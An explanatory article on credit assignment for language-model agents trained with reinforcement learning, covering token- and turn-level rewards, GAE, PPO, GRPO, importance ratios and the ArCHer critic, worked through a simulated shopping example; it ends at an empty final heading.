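# Credit assignment for language model agents: rewards for sentences and turns, updates to tokens

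## What is credit assignment, and what do tokens, sentences and turns have to do with it?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's actions caused a later reward. A chess player who resigns on move 60 may have lost the game on move 22, but the result alone doesn't show that. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) attribute the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on reward, and cite a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky for the name.

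A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, gives a probability for each possible next token. Developers now train such models as agents that search the web, run code or use software over many rounds. In that work, a search query, a command or a step of an argument succeeds or fails, and each of these is many tokens long, but training can only change the probabilities of tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, therefore splits the problem for agents into two parts, finding which round of the interaction mattered and finding which tokens within that round mattered.

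Suppose a shopping agent is told to buy a black queen-sized bed for less than 300 dollars. It writes "search[bed]" (4 tokens), and the shop returns a page of results. It then picks a product by writing its full title (20 tokens), and the shop returns that product's page. Last, it writes the command to buy (6 tokens). The episode ends there, and the agent gets a single reward for all 30 tokens, which is 1 if the bed fits the instruction and 0 if it does not.

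The set-up is a simplified version of a real benchmark, *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which simulates a store with 1.18 million Amazon products. An agent searches, clicks through pages and finally buys a product. Its reward can also fall between 0 and 1, depending on how many of the requested attributes and options the product has and whether the price is within the limit, though only a 1 counts as success. The agent still receives the reward only once, when it buys.

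### One episode, two decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a rule for how an action leads to the next state, and rewards. The shopping episode fits this description in two ways.

In the token-level process each token is an action, so the agent makes 30 decisions. The state is all the text so far: the instruction, the pages the shop has returned, and the tokens already written. Within a response, the effect of an action is certain, because the next state is the old text plus the new token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that all the randomness within a response therefore comes from the model's choice of token. Outside text enters the state only after tokens 4 and 24, when the shop sends a page.

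In the turn-level process, each complete response is an action, so the agent makes three decisions and the environment responds after each. Zhang treats this process as partially observable because the agent sees a page but not the full state behind it. In WebShop, for instance, the agent can't see the list of attributes used for scoring. Zhang also describes the environment's response as random in general. WebShop is an exception because its search engine always returns the same results for the same query, but a live website or a human customer would be less predictable.

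*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), a training method built around a critic that evaluates whole responses, nests the token-level process inside the turn-level one. Each turn-level action is a complete run of the token-level process, which stops when the model emits its end-of-text token.

Papers use different names for the larger unit. Zhou and colleagues call it an "utterance", and other papers call it an "action" or a "step". "Sentence" can mean one literal sentence in a response or everything the agent writes before the environment responds. Here, a turn is one complete response between two observations, and a sentence is a literal sentence. "Sentence-level reward" is broader and covers any reward or value attached to a unit larger than a token and smaller than the episode, such as a sentence, a reasoning step or a turn. The shopping agent has no sentence-level reward, since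 its single 1 or 0 is an outcome-only reward.

### Value, advantage and the TD error

The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the more steps away it is, so its effect depends on whether a step is a token or a turn. With $\gamma = 1$, a common setting for language models, this choice doesn't affect the return, which is the final reward of 1 or 0 from any point in the shopping episode.

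The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent carries on with its present policy. Fix the next action as well and the expected return becomes $Q(s,a)$. The difference between them is the advantage of the action:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action did better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Nobody has the true values to hand, so many methods train a critic, a second model that predicts them. Its predictions give a quick estimate of how much one step changed the outlook, the temporal-difference (TD) error:

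$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the critic gives the shopping agent a 0.5 chance of success at the start. The vague search brings up mostly unsuitable beds, and the prediction drops to 0.4. The agent still picks a good one, the prediction rises to 0.9, and the purchase earns the reward of 1. With turns as the actions and no discount, the three TD errors are −0.1, +0.5 and +0.1. They add up to 0.5, the difference between the final reward and the opening prediction, so the critic has divided that difference among the three turns. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the TD error equals the advantage on average if the critic is exact. Errors in the critic's predictions carry over into the TD errors.

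### From rewards to updates: REINFORCE, GAE, PPO and GRPO

Nearly all methods in this field are policy gradient methods, which sample some behaviour, then raise or lower the log-probability of the sampled actions according to how well they turned out. They differ mainly in the number by which they multiply each action's log-probability.

REINFORCE is the oldest of them and multiplies every action by the same number:

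$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

This update makes every action of the episode more likely in proportion to how far the reward $R$ exceeded a baseline $b$. Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability the policy gave the action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The shop's pages appear in the states but receive no update, because their probabilities do not depend on $\theta$.

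Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward when all weights share the same learning rate. So treating all 30 tokens alike is correct on average. A token that makes no difference appears in both good and bad episodes, and the updates to its probability cancel out over enough episodes. This can take many episodes. Williams found the episodic version of the algorithm especially slow and thought this unsurprising, since it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

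Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which comes from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, uses a critic to give each action a number of its own:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

In words: credit an action with its own TD error plus all later ones, each counting for less the further off it is. The trace parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the later ones fade. For the three turns of the shopping episode the formula gives these advantages:

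| λ | Search (4 tokens) | Pick a bed (20 tokens) | Buy (6 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | +0.175 | +0.55 | +0.1 |
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

The vague search's advantage is negative at $\lambda = 0$, solely because the critic gives the results page a low value, and positive at $\lambda = 1$, because the episode ends in success. Neither estimate is clearly right. The $\lambda = 1$ estimate introduces no bias however poor the critic is, but it is noisy because it includes the randomness of everything that happens after the action. The $\lambda = 0$ estimate is much less noisy but only as good as the critic. With tokens as the actions, the formula is the same but runs over 30 TD errors instead of three.

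Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) deals with a separate worry, which is how far to move the policy on the strength of one batch of episodes. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

PPO's clipped objective follows the advantage, but it stops rewarding a change once the action's probability has moved by more than a fraction $\epsilon$. The importance ratio $\rho_t$ compares the action's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that produced the batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective further. The clip matters because PPO goes over the same batch several times. *Proximal Policy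 Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports an average score of 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it on seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average without the clip is negative because one task went very badly.

When PPO trains a language model on outcome-only reward, it usually assigns the whole reward to the last token, and GAE uses the critic's predictions to carry it back to earlier tokens. Shen and colleagues note that the critic has to be about as large as the policy and tends to become unstable when rewards are sparse or binary.

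Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the critic. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same task (64 per question in the original experiments), and attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

for every token $t$ in it. These advantages go into PPO's clipped formula, averaged over the $n_i$ tokens of each attempt (which gives $C_i$) and then over attempts, minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

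$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{C_1+\dots+C_G}{G}\Big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big], \qquad C_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_{i,t}\big)$$

In words: grade each attempt against the others at the same task, and give all its tokens the same grade.

Suppose the shopping agent tries four times and receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gives ±0.87.) All 30 tokens of the successful first attempt receive +1, including those in the vague search. If the agent searched carefully on its second attempt and then clicked on a bed of the wrong size, the careful search receives −1 along with the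 click. Giving every token in a unit the same advantage is called broadcasting. If all four attempts had succeeded or all four had failed, the differences from the mean would be zero and the rewards would produce no update.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with sentence-level rewards. A reward model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

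### Actions that last more than one step

The idea of treating a run of small actions as one large one is much older than language models and is called hierarchical reinforcement learning. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave it a standard form, the option. An option has an initiation set, which lists the states where it may start; a policy, which picks the small actions while it runs; and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. One example in the paper is opening a door. The option is available where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. The many small decisions involved count as a single decision at the upper level, which is a semi-Markov decision process because its actions take varying amounts of time.

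An experiment by Sutton and colleagues, set in four connected rooms on a grid, shows how this helps with delayed reward. When the planner used single moves, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per iteration, and after two iterations most cells still had their initial value of zero. With eight options that each walk to a doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two iterations. Similarly, if values in the shopping episode move back one decision at a time, the reward takes 30 steps to affect the value at the start of the token-level process, but only three in the turn-level process. Coarse actions are not always enough, though. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner needed single moves as well as the doorway options to solve the task.

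A turn can naturally be treated as an option. It can start whenever the environment has responded, its policy is the model's next-token distribution, and it ends when the model emits the token that closes its response, after 4, 20 or 6 steps. The fit is imperfect because the doorway options were few and had policies worked out in advance, whereas the shopping agent can write any string as its turn, and training has to change the policy within the turn.

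### How long real episodes are

Most practical tasks take far more than thirty tokens. Zhang puts a typical solution to a grade-school mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to more than 30,000, all in a single response. Agent tasks take 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely total 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, Zhang reports an average of about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn.

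A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit of information, however long the episode. Spreading that reward over 500 tokens has proved workable. Zhang calls the uniform advantage of GRPO and REINFORCE crude but good enough for shorter episodes, and Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic dominate current practice and that nearly all methods assign credit from the complete observed return. But the noise grows with the length of the episode, because the effect of each action is mixed up with the effects of all the others. In an episode of 64 turns, a wrong command on turn 3 can make the task fail, and broadcasting then gives the 61 turns after it the same negative advantage, even if the agent did everything right in them.

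## Why must a reward for a whole sentence become updates to single tokens?

Suppose the shopping agent's developers already know the correct advantage of every turn, say +0.5 for picking the bed. They still can't train the turn directly, because the model outputs only next-token probabilities. Training can make the 20-token product title more likely only by making its tokens more likely, each given the text before it.

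### The log-probability of a turn

Write $u$ for a turn, $y_1,\dots,y_L$ for its tokens and $s$ for all the text that precedes it. The probability of the turn is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(u\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s,y_{<i})$$

If the model gives the four tokens of "search[bed]" the probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9, the whole turn has probability 0.09, the product of the four. Their logarithms (−0.69, −0.22, −1.39 and −0.11) add up to −2.41, the logarithm of 0.09. The probability of the token that closes the response is one of the factors, so the decision to stop is part of the turn.

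Taking the gradient of both sides and multiplying by the turn's advantage gives

$$A(s,u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}A(s,u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s,y_{<i})$$

The left side is the REINFORCE update for a single action, the turn. The right side is the update from broadcasting, which gives all $L$ tokens the same advantage. So if the turn's advantage is exact, broadcasting it gives the correct gradient on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the identity for a single response to a prompt. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove it for agents with many turns, provided that the token-level and turn-level descriptions share the same rewards and stopping rules and that $\gamma = 1$. Their training method is called MPO.

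### What broadcasting costs

Broadcasting one advantage to every token in a turn adds variance to the updates. Suppose the agent writes a 20-token turn in which one token decides whether a purchase succeeds. That token is the size, "queen" or "twin", and the two are equally likely. The other 19 tokens are a remark whose wording doesn't affect the outcome. The exact advantage is +0.5 or −0.5 for the deciding token and 0 for every other token, but broadcasting gives all 20 tokens +0.5 or −0.5. Each wording of the remark appears with "queen" as often as with "twin", so the updates to the remark's tokens are only noise.

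Ren and colleagues show that, in general, a turn's exact advantage is the sum of its tokens' exact advantages. Each token's advantage is the change in expected return when the model writes it, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum. Broadcasting the turn's advantage to every token therefore multiplies each token's gradient by its own advantage plus those of the other $L-1$ tokens in the turn. The other terms average to zero, but if the choices are independent and equally variable, they make the variance of the update roughly $L$ times what it would be with exact token advantages. Training then needs about $L$ times as many samples for the same precision. In real turns the factor is smaller than $L$, because the model is almost certain of many tokens and their gradients are near zero.

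### Other ways to pass a turn's reward to its tokens

A developer can reduce the noise with the usual PPO setup, which puts the reward on the last token and uses a token-level critic to spread it across the sentence. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes a version in which the other tokens receive only a penalty for drifting from a reference model. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction when that token is added. If the critic is exact, this change is the true token advantage, without noise from the other tokens.

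A poor critic can make the update point the wrong way. Ren and colleagues construct a four-token turn in which the first token leads to a return of either 0.55 or 0.45, with equal probability, and the other three tokens are fixed. The critic is right at the start and end of the turn but wrong by 0.2 in between, predicting 0.35 after the better token and 0.65 after the worse one. Token-level GAE with $\lambda = 0.8$ gives the better token an advantage of −0.048. Computing the advantage only from the predictions at the turn's boundaries gives the correct value, +0.05.

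The remaining option is to start from the turn's advantage and distribute it unevenly over the turn's tokens. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called FACTOR, which multiplies the advantage by token weights that average 1 within each turn. MPO instead adds a correction to each token, and these corrections average 0 over the turn. Both methods keep the turn's average credit fixed, but that doesn't guarantee the right gradient, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge for FACTOR. In the example above, concentrating the weights on "queen" would remove most of the noise, but concentrating them on the remark would remove most of the useful signal.

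### Length coupling

Even with the advantages settled, the way the software averages the loss can change how much each turn counts. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, one of 6 tokens with a credit of 0.6 and one of 3 tokens with a credit of 1.0. Under a loss averaged over all tokens, each token brings its action's credit into the total, so the action with the lower credit contributes more:

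| Action | Credit | Contribution to the sum over tokens | Contribution after averaging within the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 0.6 | 3.6 (55%) | 0.6 (37.5%) |
| 3 tokens | 1.0 | 3.0 (45%) | 1.0 (62.5%) |

The last column shows their remedy, the action-mean loss. It averages over the $L_k$ tokens of each action $k$ first, and then over the $N$ actions:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{i=1}^{L_k}\min\big(\rho_{k,i}\hat A_{k,i},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{k,i},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_{k,i}\big)$$

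Before the policy changes, every ratio $\rho_{k,i}$ is 1, so each action contributes exactly its credit, whatever its length. Ma and colleagues compared the two losses on WebShop, ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulator) and ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments), with three training runs per setting. Averaging within actions raised FACTOR's success rate by 1.7 points on ALFWorld, 2.0 on WebShop and 3.8 on ScienceWorld. It raised the success rate of their baseline, the earlier method SERL, by 1.3, 1.4 and 2.4 points respectively.

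Dividing each action's update by the action's length shrinks the updates to long actions. By the log-probability identity, the gradient of a turn is the sum of its token gradients, not their average, so a 6-token action with a credit of 0.6 should contribute six token gradients, each multiplied by 0.6. Averaging over all tokens in the batch keeps those proportions because it divides every gradient by the same number.

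Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, make this objection to the length normalisation in GRPO, which divides by the length of the whole response. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 4,096 mathematics problems, and adding length normalisation lowered its scores, although training remained stable. The model's responses could run to 32,768 tokens, while Ma and colleagues limited each generation to 512, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. One plausible reason the action-mean loss helps is that estimated credits contain errors, and an error in the credit for a long action affects more tokens. The support for its advantage in the agent tasks is empirical and does not come from the identity.

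### Importance ratios for tokens and for turns

The discussion so far assumes that the policy being updated is the one that wrote the turn. The first update step on a batch changes the policy, so later steps need an importance ratio to correct for the difference. Because a turn's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its importance ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios.

Suppose the first update changes the probabilities of the four tokens in "search[bed]" by factors of 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.0. Existing methods would weight the tokens as follows:

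| Ratio | Used in | Weights on the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's own ratio | PPO, GRPO | 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 1.0 |
| Product over the turn | Turn-PPO, MPO | 1.188 for all |
| Geometric mean of the token ratios | GSPO | 1.044 for all |
| Product up to the current token | CTPO | 1.1, 0.99, 1.188, 1.188 |

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out that a token's own ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for the text before it, which still comes from the old policy. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exact correction for a token is the product of its own ratio and those of all earlier tokens, and builds this into a method called CTPO. Including the ratios of later tokens is still correct on average, because those ratios average 1, but it adds variance.

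That variance can be very large. If the token ratios are independent and each has a variance of 0.01, then by Zhang and colleagues' formula their product has a variance of 0.22 over 20 tokens and about 144 over 500. The product is also hard to clip, because small changes to each token compound. If training makes each of 20 tokens 2% more likely, the turn becomes 49% more likely, far beyond the 20% limit set by a clip of 0.2. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the product for each turn and clip the turn as a unit, but they suggest the geometric mean as an option for stability.

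The geometric mean comes from Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, designed for single responses:

$$s(u)=\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(u\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(u\mid s)}\Big)^{1/L}$$

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) argues that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward", so a method that rewards a whole response should also correct and clip the whole response. Taking the $L$-th root keeps the ratio in the same range for short and long responses, but the correction is no longer exact. The ratio then stays so close to 1 that GSPO clips it at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned more from the same amount of computation.

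Their model was a mixture of experts, which runs only a small part of its network for each token. After one update, about 10% of the parts it activated for the same text had changed, which made single-token ratios fluctuate. The probability of the whole response was much steadier.

It is less clear that the ratio itself causes GSPO's gain. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares two versions of GSPO on the same kind of model, one that kept the response-level ratio as a weight and one that dropped it but kept the response-level clipping. Their learning curves mostly overlapped, so clipping whole responses may explain most of the gain.

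### How much do token ratios lose?

For a small update, using token ratios instead of the ratio for the whole response changes very little. If each token's ratio is $1+\delta_i$ and the $\delta_i$ are small, the product is close to $1+\sum_i\delta_i$. In the "search[bed]" example, the sum gives 1.2 and the product 1.188. Zheng and colleagues use this approximation to justify training on token ratios when the reward belongs to the whole response. They also found that when they took several steps per batch, training was stable only if they both clipped the updates and reused the experts chosen when the text was generated. Otherwise it collapsed early. Token ratios can therefore work even in the kind of model that was difficult to train with GRPO.

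Ren and colleagues prove a similar result for turns. If a method gives every token its turn's advantage, token ratios and turn ratios produce the same gradient at the old policy and differ only once the policy has changed. Token ratios then miss the joint effect of changes to several tokens. Suppose a turn consists of two words, each a fair coin toss, with an advantage of +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. If training raises the probability of heads to 0.6 for both words, they match 52% of the time, and the expected advantage rises from 0 to 0.04. The objective with turn ratios also rises by 0.04, but the objective with token ratios stays at 0, because heads is no better than tails for either word while the other is still a fair coin toss.

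MPO's Theorem 2 puts a limit on the discrepancy. Let $S_{\text{turn}}$ be the improvement predicted from turn ratios and exact turn advantages, and $S_{\text{token}}$ the improvement predicted from token ratios and exact token advantages. For an episode of $N$ turns with at most $L$ tokens each,

$$|S_{\text{turn}}-S_{\text{token}}|\le 2N A_{\max}\,L(L-1)\,\alpha^2$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a token's advantage, and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions at any point. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of tokens. The factor $L(L-1)$ appears because the old and new distributions over the turn's first $i-1$ tokens can differ by up to $(i-1)\alpha$, and these differences add up over the turn.

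Ren and colleagues also prove that the true improvement is at least $S_{\text{turn}}$ minus a penalty for drift across turns. For a method that uses $S_{\text{token}}$, the bound above must be subtracted as well. With 3 turns of 20 tokens, $A_{\max}=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, this extra penalty is 0.23. With 64 turns of 2,000 tokens it exceeds 50,000, although a reward between 0 and 1 can't improve by more than 1. Turn ratios therefore have the better worst-case guarantee, but for realistic episodes the bound is far too loose to predict how much training will suffer.

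### Turn ratios with separate token advantages

Using a turn ratio creates a new problem if tokens have different advantages, because the division of credit within the turn is lost. Multiplying every token's advantage by the same ratio $\rho$ and adding the results gives $\rho\sum_i \hat A_i$, and the gradient of this expression depends on the advantages only through their sum.

MPO avoids this with a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates. Token $i$ receives the ratio

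$$\tilde\rho_i=\rho_i\cdot\mathrm{sg}\Big[\prod_{j\ne i}\rho_j\Big]$$

where sg marks the constant part. For the third token of "search[bed]" this is 1.2 times a constant 0.99, or 1.188, the same value as for every other token in the turn. Its gradient, however, is $\rho\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s,y_{<i})$, which involves only the third token. Each token therefore keeps its own advantage, while the whole turn determines the weight and the clipping. Zheng and colleagues had already proposed a similar construction for GSPO, with multi-turn training in mind.

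To test the ratio separately, Ren and colleagues trained MPO with token ratios instead of turn ratios and left its advantage estimator unchanged. These are the percentages of tasks solved in one attempt on three sets of questions that require search:

| Benchmark | 4B model, token ratios | 4B model, turn ratios | 30B model, token ratios | 30B model, turn ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 45.72 | 48.08 | 48.27 | 50.32 |
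| GAIA | 36.35 | 39.47 | 41.23 | 43.42 |
| HLE | 8.89 | 9.92 | 9.45 | 10.03 |

Turn ratios also did better on every other measure, for a total of 18 out of 18 across both model sizes. The evidence is thin, because Ren and colleagues did only one training run per setting and reported its best checkpoint. They evaluated each checkpoint five times, which reduces noise in the test but doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. Switching to turn ratios also changes what gets clipped, so, as with GSPO, the experiment doesn't show whether the gains came from better correction or better clipping.

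### Why treating the turn as one action is not enough

Treating a whole turn as one action may be simpler than treating each token as one. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments for agents, compares three choices of action. If each token is an action, episodes last thousands of steps and it is hard to decide what reward each token should get. If the whole interaction is one action, GRPO applies directly, but every turn gets the same advantage. Liu and colleagues prefer to treat each response as one action, which allows each turn its own reward.

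That choice leaves an enormous set of possible actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{20}$ possible turns of four tokens and $10^{100}$ of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even ten sensible options for each token would give $10^{20}$ sensible turns of 20 tokens. A language agent will rarely write the same long turn twice, so it can't learn the turn's value by averaging the results of repeated tries.

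A training algorithm could estimate a turn's value by continuing the episode from that point several times. Liu and colleagues reject this for long episodes because the number of continuations grows exponentially. With eight continuations branching from every turn, three turns need 512 and ten turns need more than a billion. Branching only from the turns of one recorded episode reduces this to 80 continuations for ten turns, but it requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. This is often possible in a simulator but not with a live website or a human customer. Without restarts, estimating a new turn's value requires a critic that can generalise from similar turns.

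## How does a critic of whole utterances train a token-by-token policy?

ArCHer trains a critic that generalises across turns, then uses its predictions as the reward for the tokens of each turn. Zhang credits it with pioneering hierarchical training for multi-turn language model agents. The turn-level method should learn as much as possible from each episode, because an episode may involve a slow website or a human customer. The token-level method only has to find text that the critic scores highly, which it can do without interacting with the environment.

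### Earlier ways to learn from old episodes

PPO is an on-policy method, meaning it learns from episodes the current policy has just produced and then discards them. An off-policy method can also learn from episodes that earlier versions of the policy, or other agents, produced. Zhou and colleagues saw a drawback in each of the two earlier off-policy methods for dialogue.

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) trains a critic of single tokens on recorded dialogues. When the model generates text, ILQL raises the probability of tokens to which the critic assigns higher predicted returns. The critic learns by temporal-difference learning, which carries a reward back one token at a time and is therefore slow when dialogues are long. On one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, ILQL took more than 10 days to converge, while imitating the best episodes took less than a day.

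CHAI estimates the value of complete turns instead of single tokens, which shortens the sequence. Its language model is trained to imitate recorded dialogues and then frozen. The model writes several candidate replies, and CHAI sends the one with the highest predicted value, so the agent can never do better than the best candidate the frozen model writes. ArCHer uses the critic to train the language model.

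### One round of training

Each round starts with the current policy playing a batch of episodes, 128 in most of Zhou and colleagues' experiments. ArCHer saves every turn in a replay buffer, recording the state $s$, the turn $u$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.

ArCHer then updates two turn-level models, $Q$ for turns and $V$ for states, on random samples from the buffer. Their losses are

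$$\big(Q(s,u)-r-\gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big(V(s)-\bar Q(s,u')\big)^2,\quad u'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)$$

$Q$ should match the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and $V$ should match the average $Q$ of the turns that the current policy would write. The recorded turn $u$ appears only in $Q(s,u)$, and the value of what follows comes from $\bar V$, which reflects a recent version of the policy. ArCHer can therefore learn from an old turn without an importance ratio to correct for its age, even if the policy would now continue differently.

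The bars mark delayed copies of the two models. After each update, each copy's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the current model's. If the targets came from the current models, every update would also shift the targets, which can make training unstable.

A critic's errors are another danger, because the policy will drift towards any turn whose value the critic overestimates. ArCHer trains two pairs of models, which share a text encoder but have separate output layers, and takes the lower prediction each time:

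$$\hat A(s,u)=\min\big(Q_1(s,u),Q_2(s,u)\big)-\min\big(V_1(s),V_2(s)\big)$$

To update the policy, ArCHer draws a state from the buffer, has the policy write a new turn there, and applies REINFORCE with this advantage:

$$\hat A(s,u)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s,y_{<i})$$

This is the broadcasting update for a single turn. The current policy has just written the turn, so the token updates need no importance ratio either. But the states come from older policies, so the update only approximates the gradient of the current policy's expected return. Zhou and colleagues updated the critic 50 times and the policy three times per round, except in the first 10 or 20 rounds, when they trained only the critic.

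### An update on the shopping episode

Suppose the buffer contains the turn "search[bed]", which earned no immediate reward and led to a page of mostly unsuitable beds. The delayed copy $\bar V$ predicts 0.4 for that page, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the value Zhou and colleagues used for WebShop, so the target for $Q$ is $0+0.9\times0.4=0.36$. If $Q$ currently predicts 0.46, the squared error is 0.01, and the update lowers the prediction.

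To update $V$, the policy writes a new search for the same instruction, such as "search[black queen bed]". If $\bar Q$ scores this search at 0.62 and $V$ predicts 0.50 for the starting state, the update raises $V$ slightly. Over many such searches, $V$ settles near the average of their $\bar Q$ values.

For its own update, the policy writes yet another search from the starting state. The table shows what would follow from two possible searches:

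| New turn | $Q_1$, $Q_2$ | $V_1$, $V_2$ | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| search[black queen bed] (6 tokens) | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.62 − 0.50 = +0.12 |
| search[bed] (4 tokens) | 0.38, 0.36 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.36 − 0.50 = −0.14 |

The shop never runs either search. If the policy writes the longer one, all six of its tokens become more likely because the critic has learned from other episodes that specific searches tend to lead to successful purchases. If the critic is wrong, the mistake can persist until the policy tries such a search in the shop and the result enters the buffer.

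### The optional token-level baseline

Broadcasting is noisy when turns are long. ArCHer can reduce the noise with a further model, $B$, which predicts the turn's advantage from the part of the turn written so far. Token $i$ then receives

$$\hat A(s,u)-B(s,y_{<i})$$

Suppose searches that begin with "search[black" have an average advantage of +0.08. In "search[black queen bed]", the token "queen" receives 0.12 − 0.08 = +0.04 instead of +0.12, because "black" had already made a good search likely. The token "black" still receives close to +0.12 if the average advantage before it was near zero. Its credit therefore includes the effect of the words that followed, as in GAE with $\lambda=1$. Subtracting $B$ doesn't change the average gradient, because $B$ depends only on the text before the token.

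### Training on a fixed dataset

The same design can learn offline from a fixed set of recorded episodes, but the policy then never tries the turns that the critic overrates. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the critic and the policy update to rely on recorded turns.

The critic uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains $V$ with a lopsided squared error. With $d=\bar Q(s,u)-V(s)$ for a recorded turn $u$, the loss is

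$$|\tau-\mathbf 1\{d<0\}|\,d^2,\qquad 0.5\le\tau<1$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{d<0\}$ is 1 if $d$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.9$, a turn better than $V$ predicted counts nine times as much as one that was worse by the same amount. $V$ therefore moves towards the value of the better recorded turns, without asking the critic about turns that no one has tried.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trains the policy to imitate the recorded turns, weighting each by $\exp(\beta\hat A)$. If $\beta=5$ and both searches in the table above were in the dataset, the specific search would have a weight of 1.82 and the vague one 0.50. A lower $\beta$ brings the method closer to plain imitation, while a higher one gives the critic more influence but can make training unstable.

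### Why a critic of turns should be more accurate

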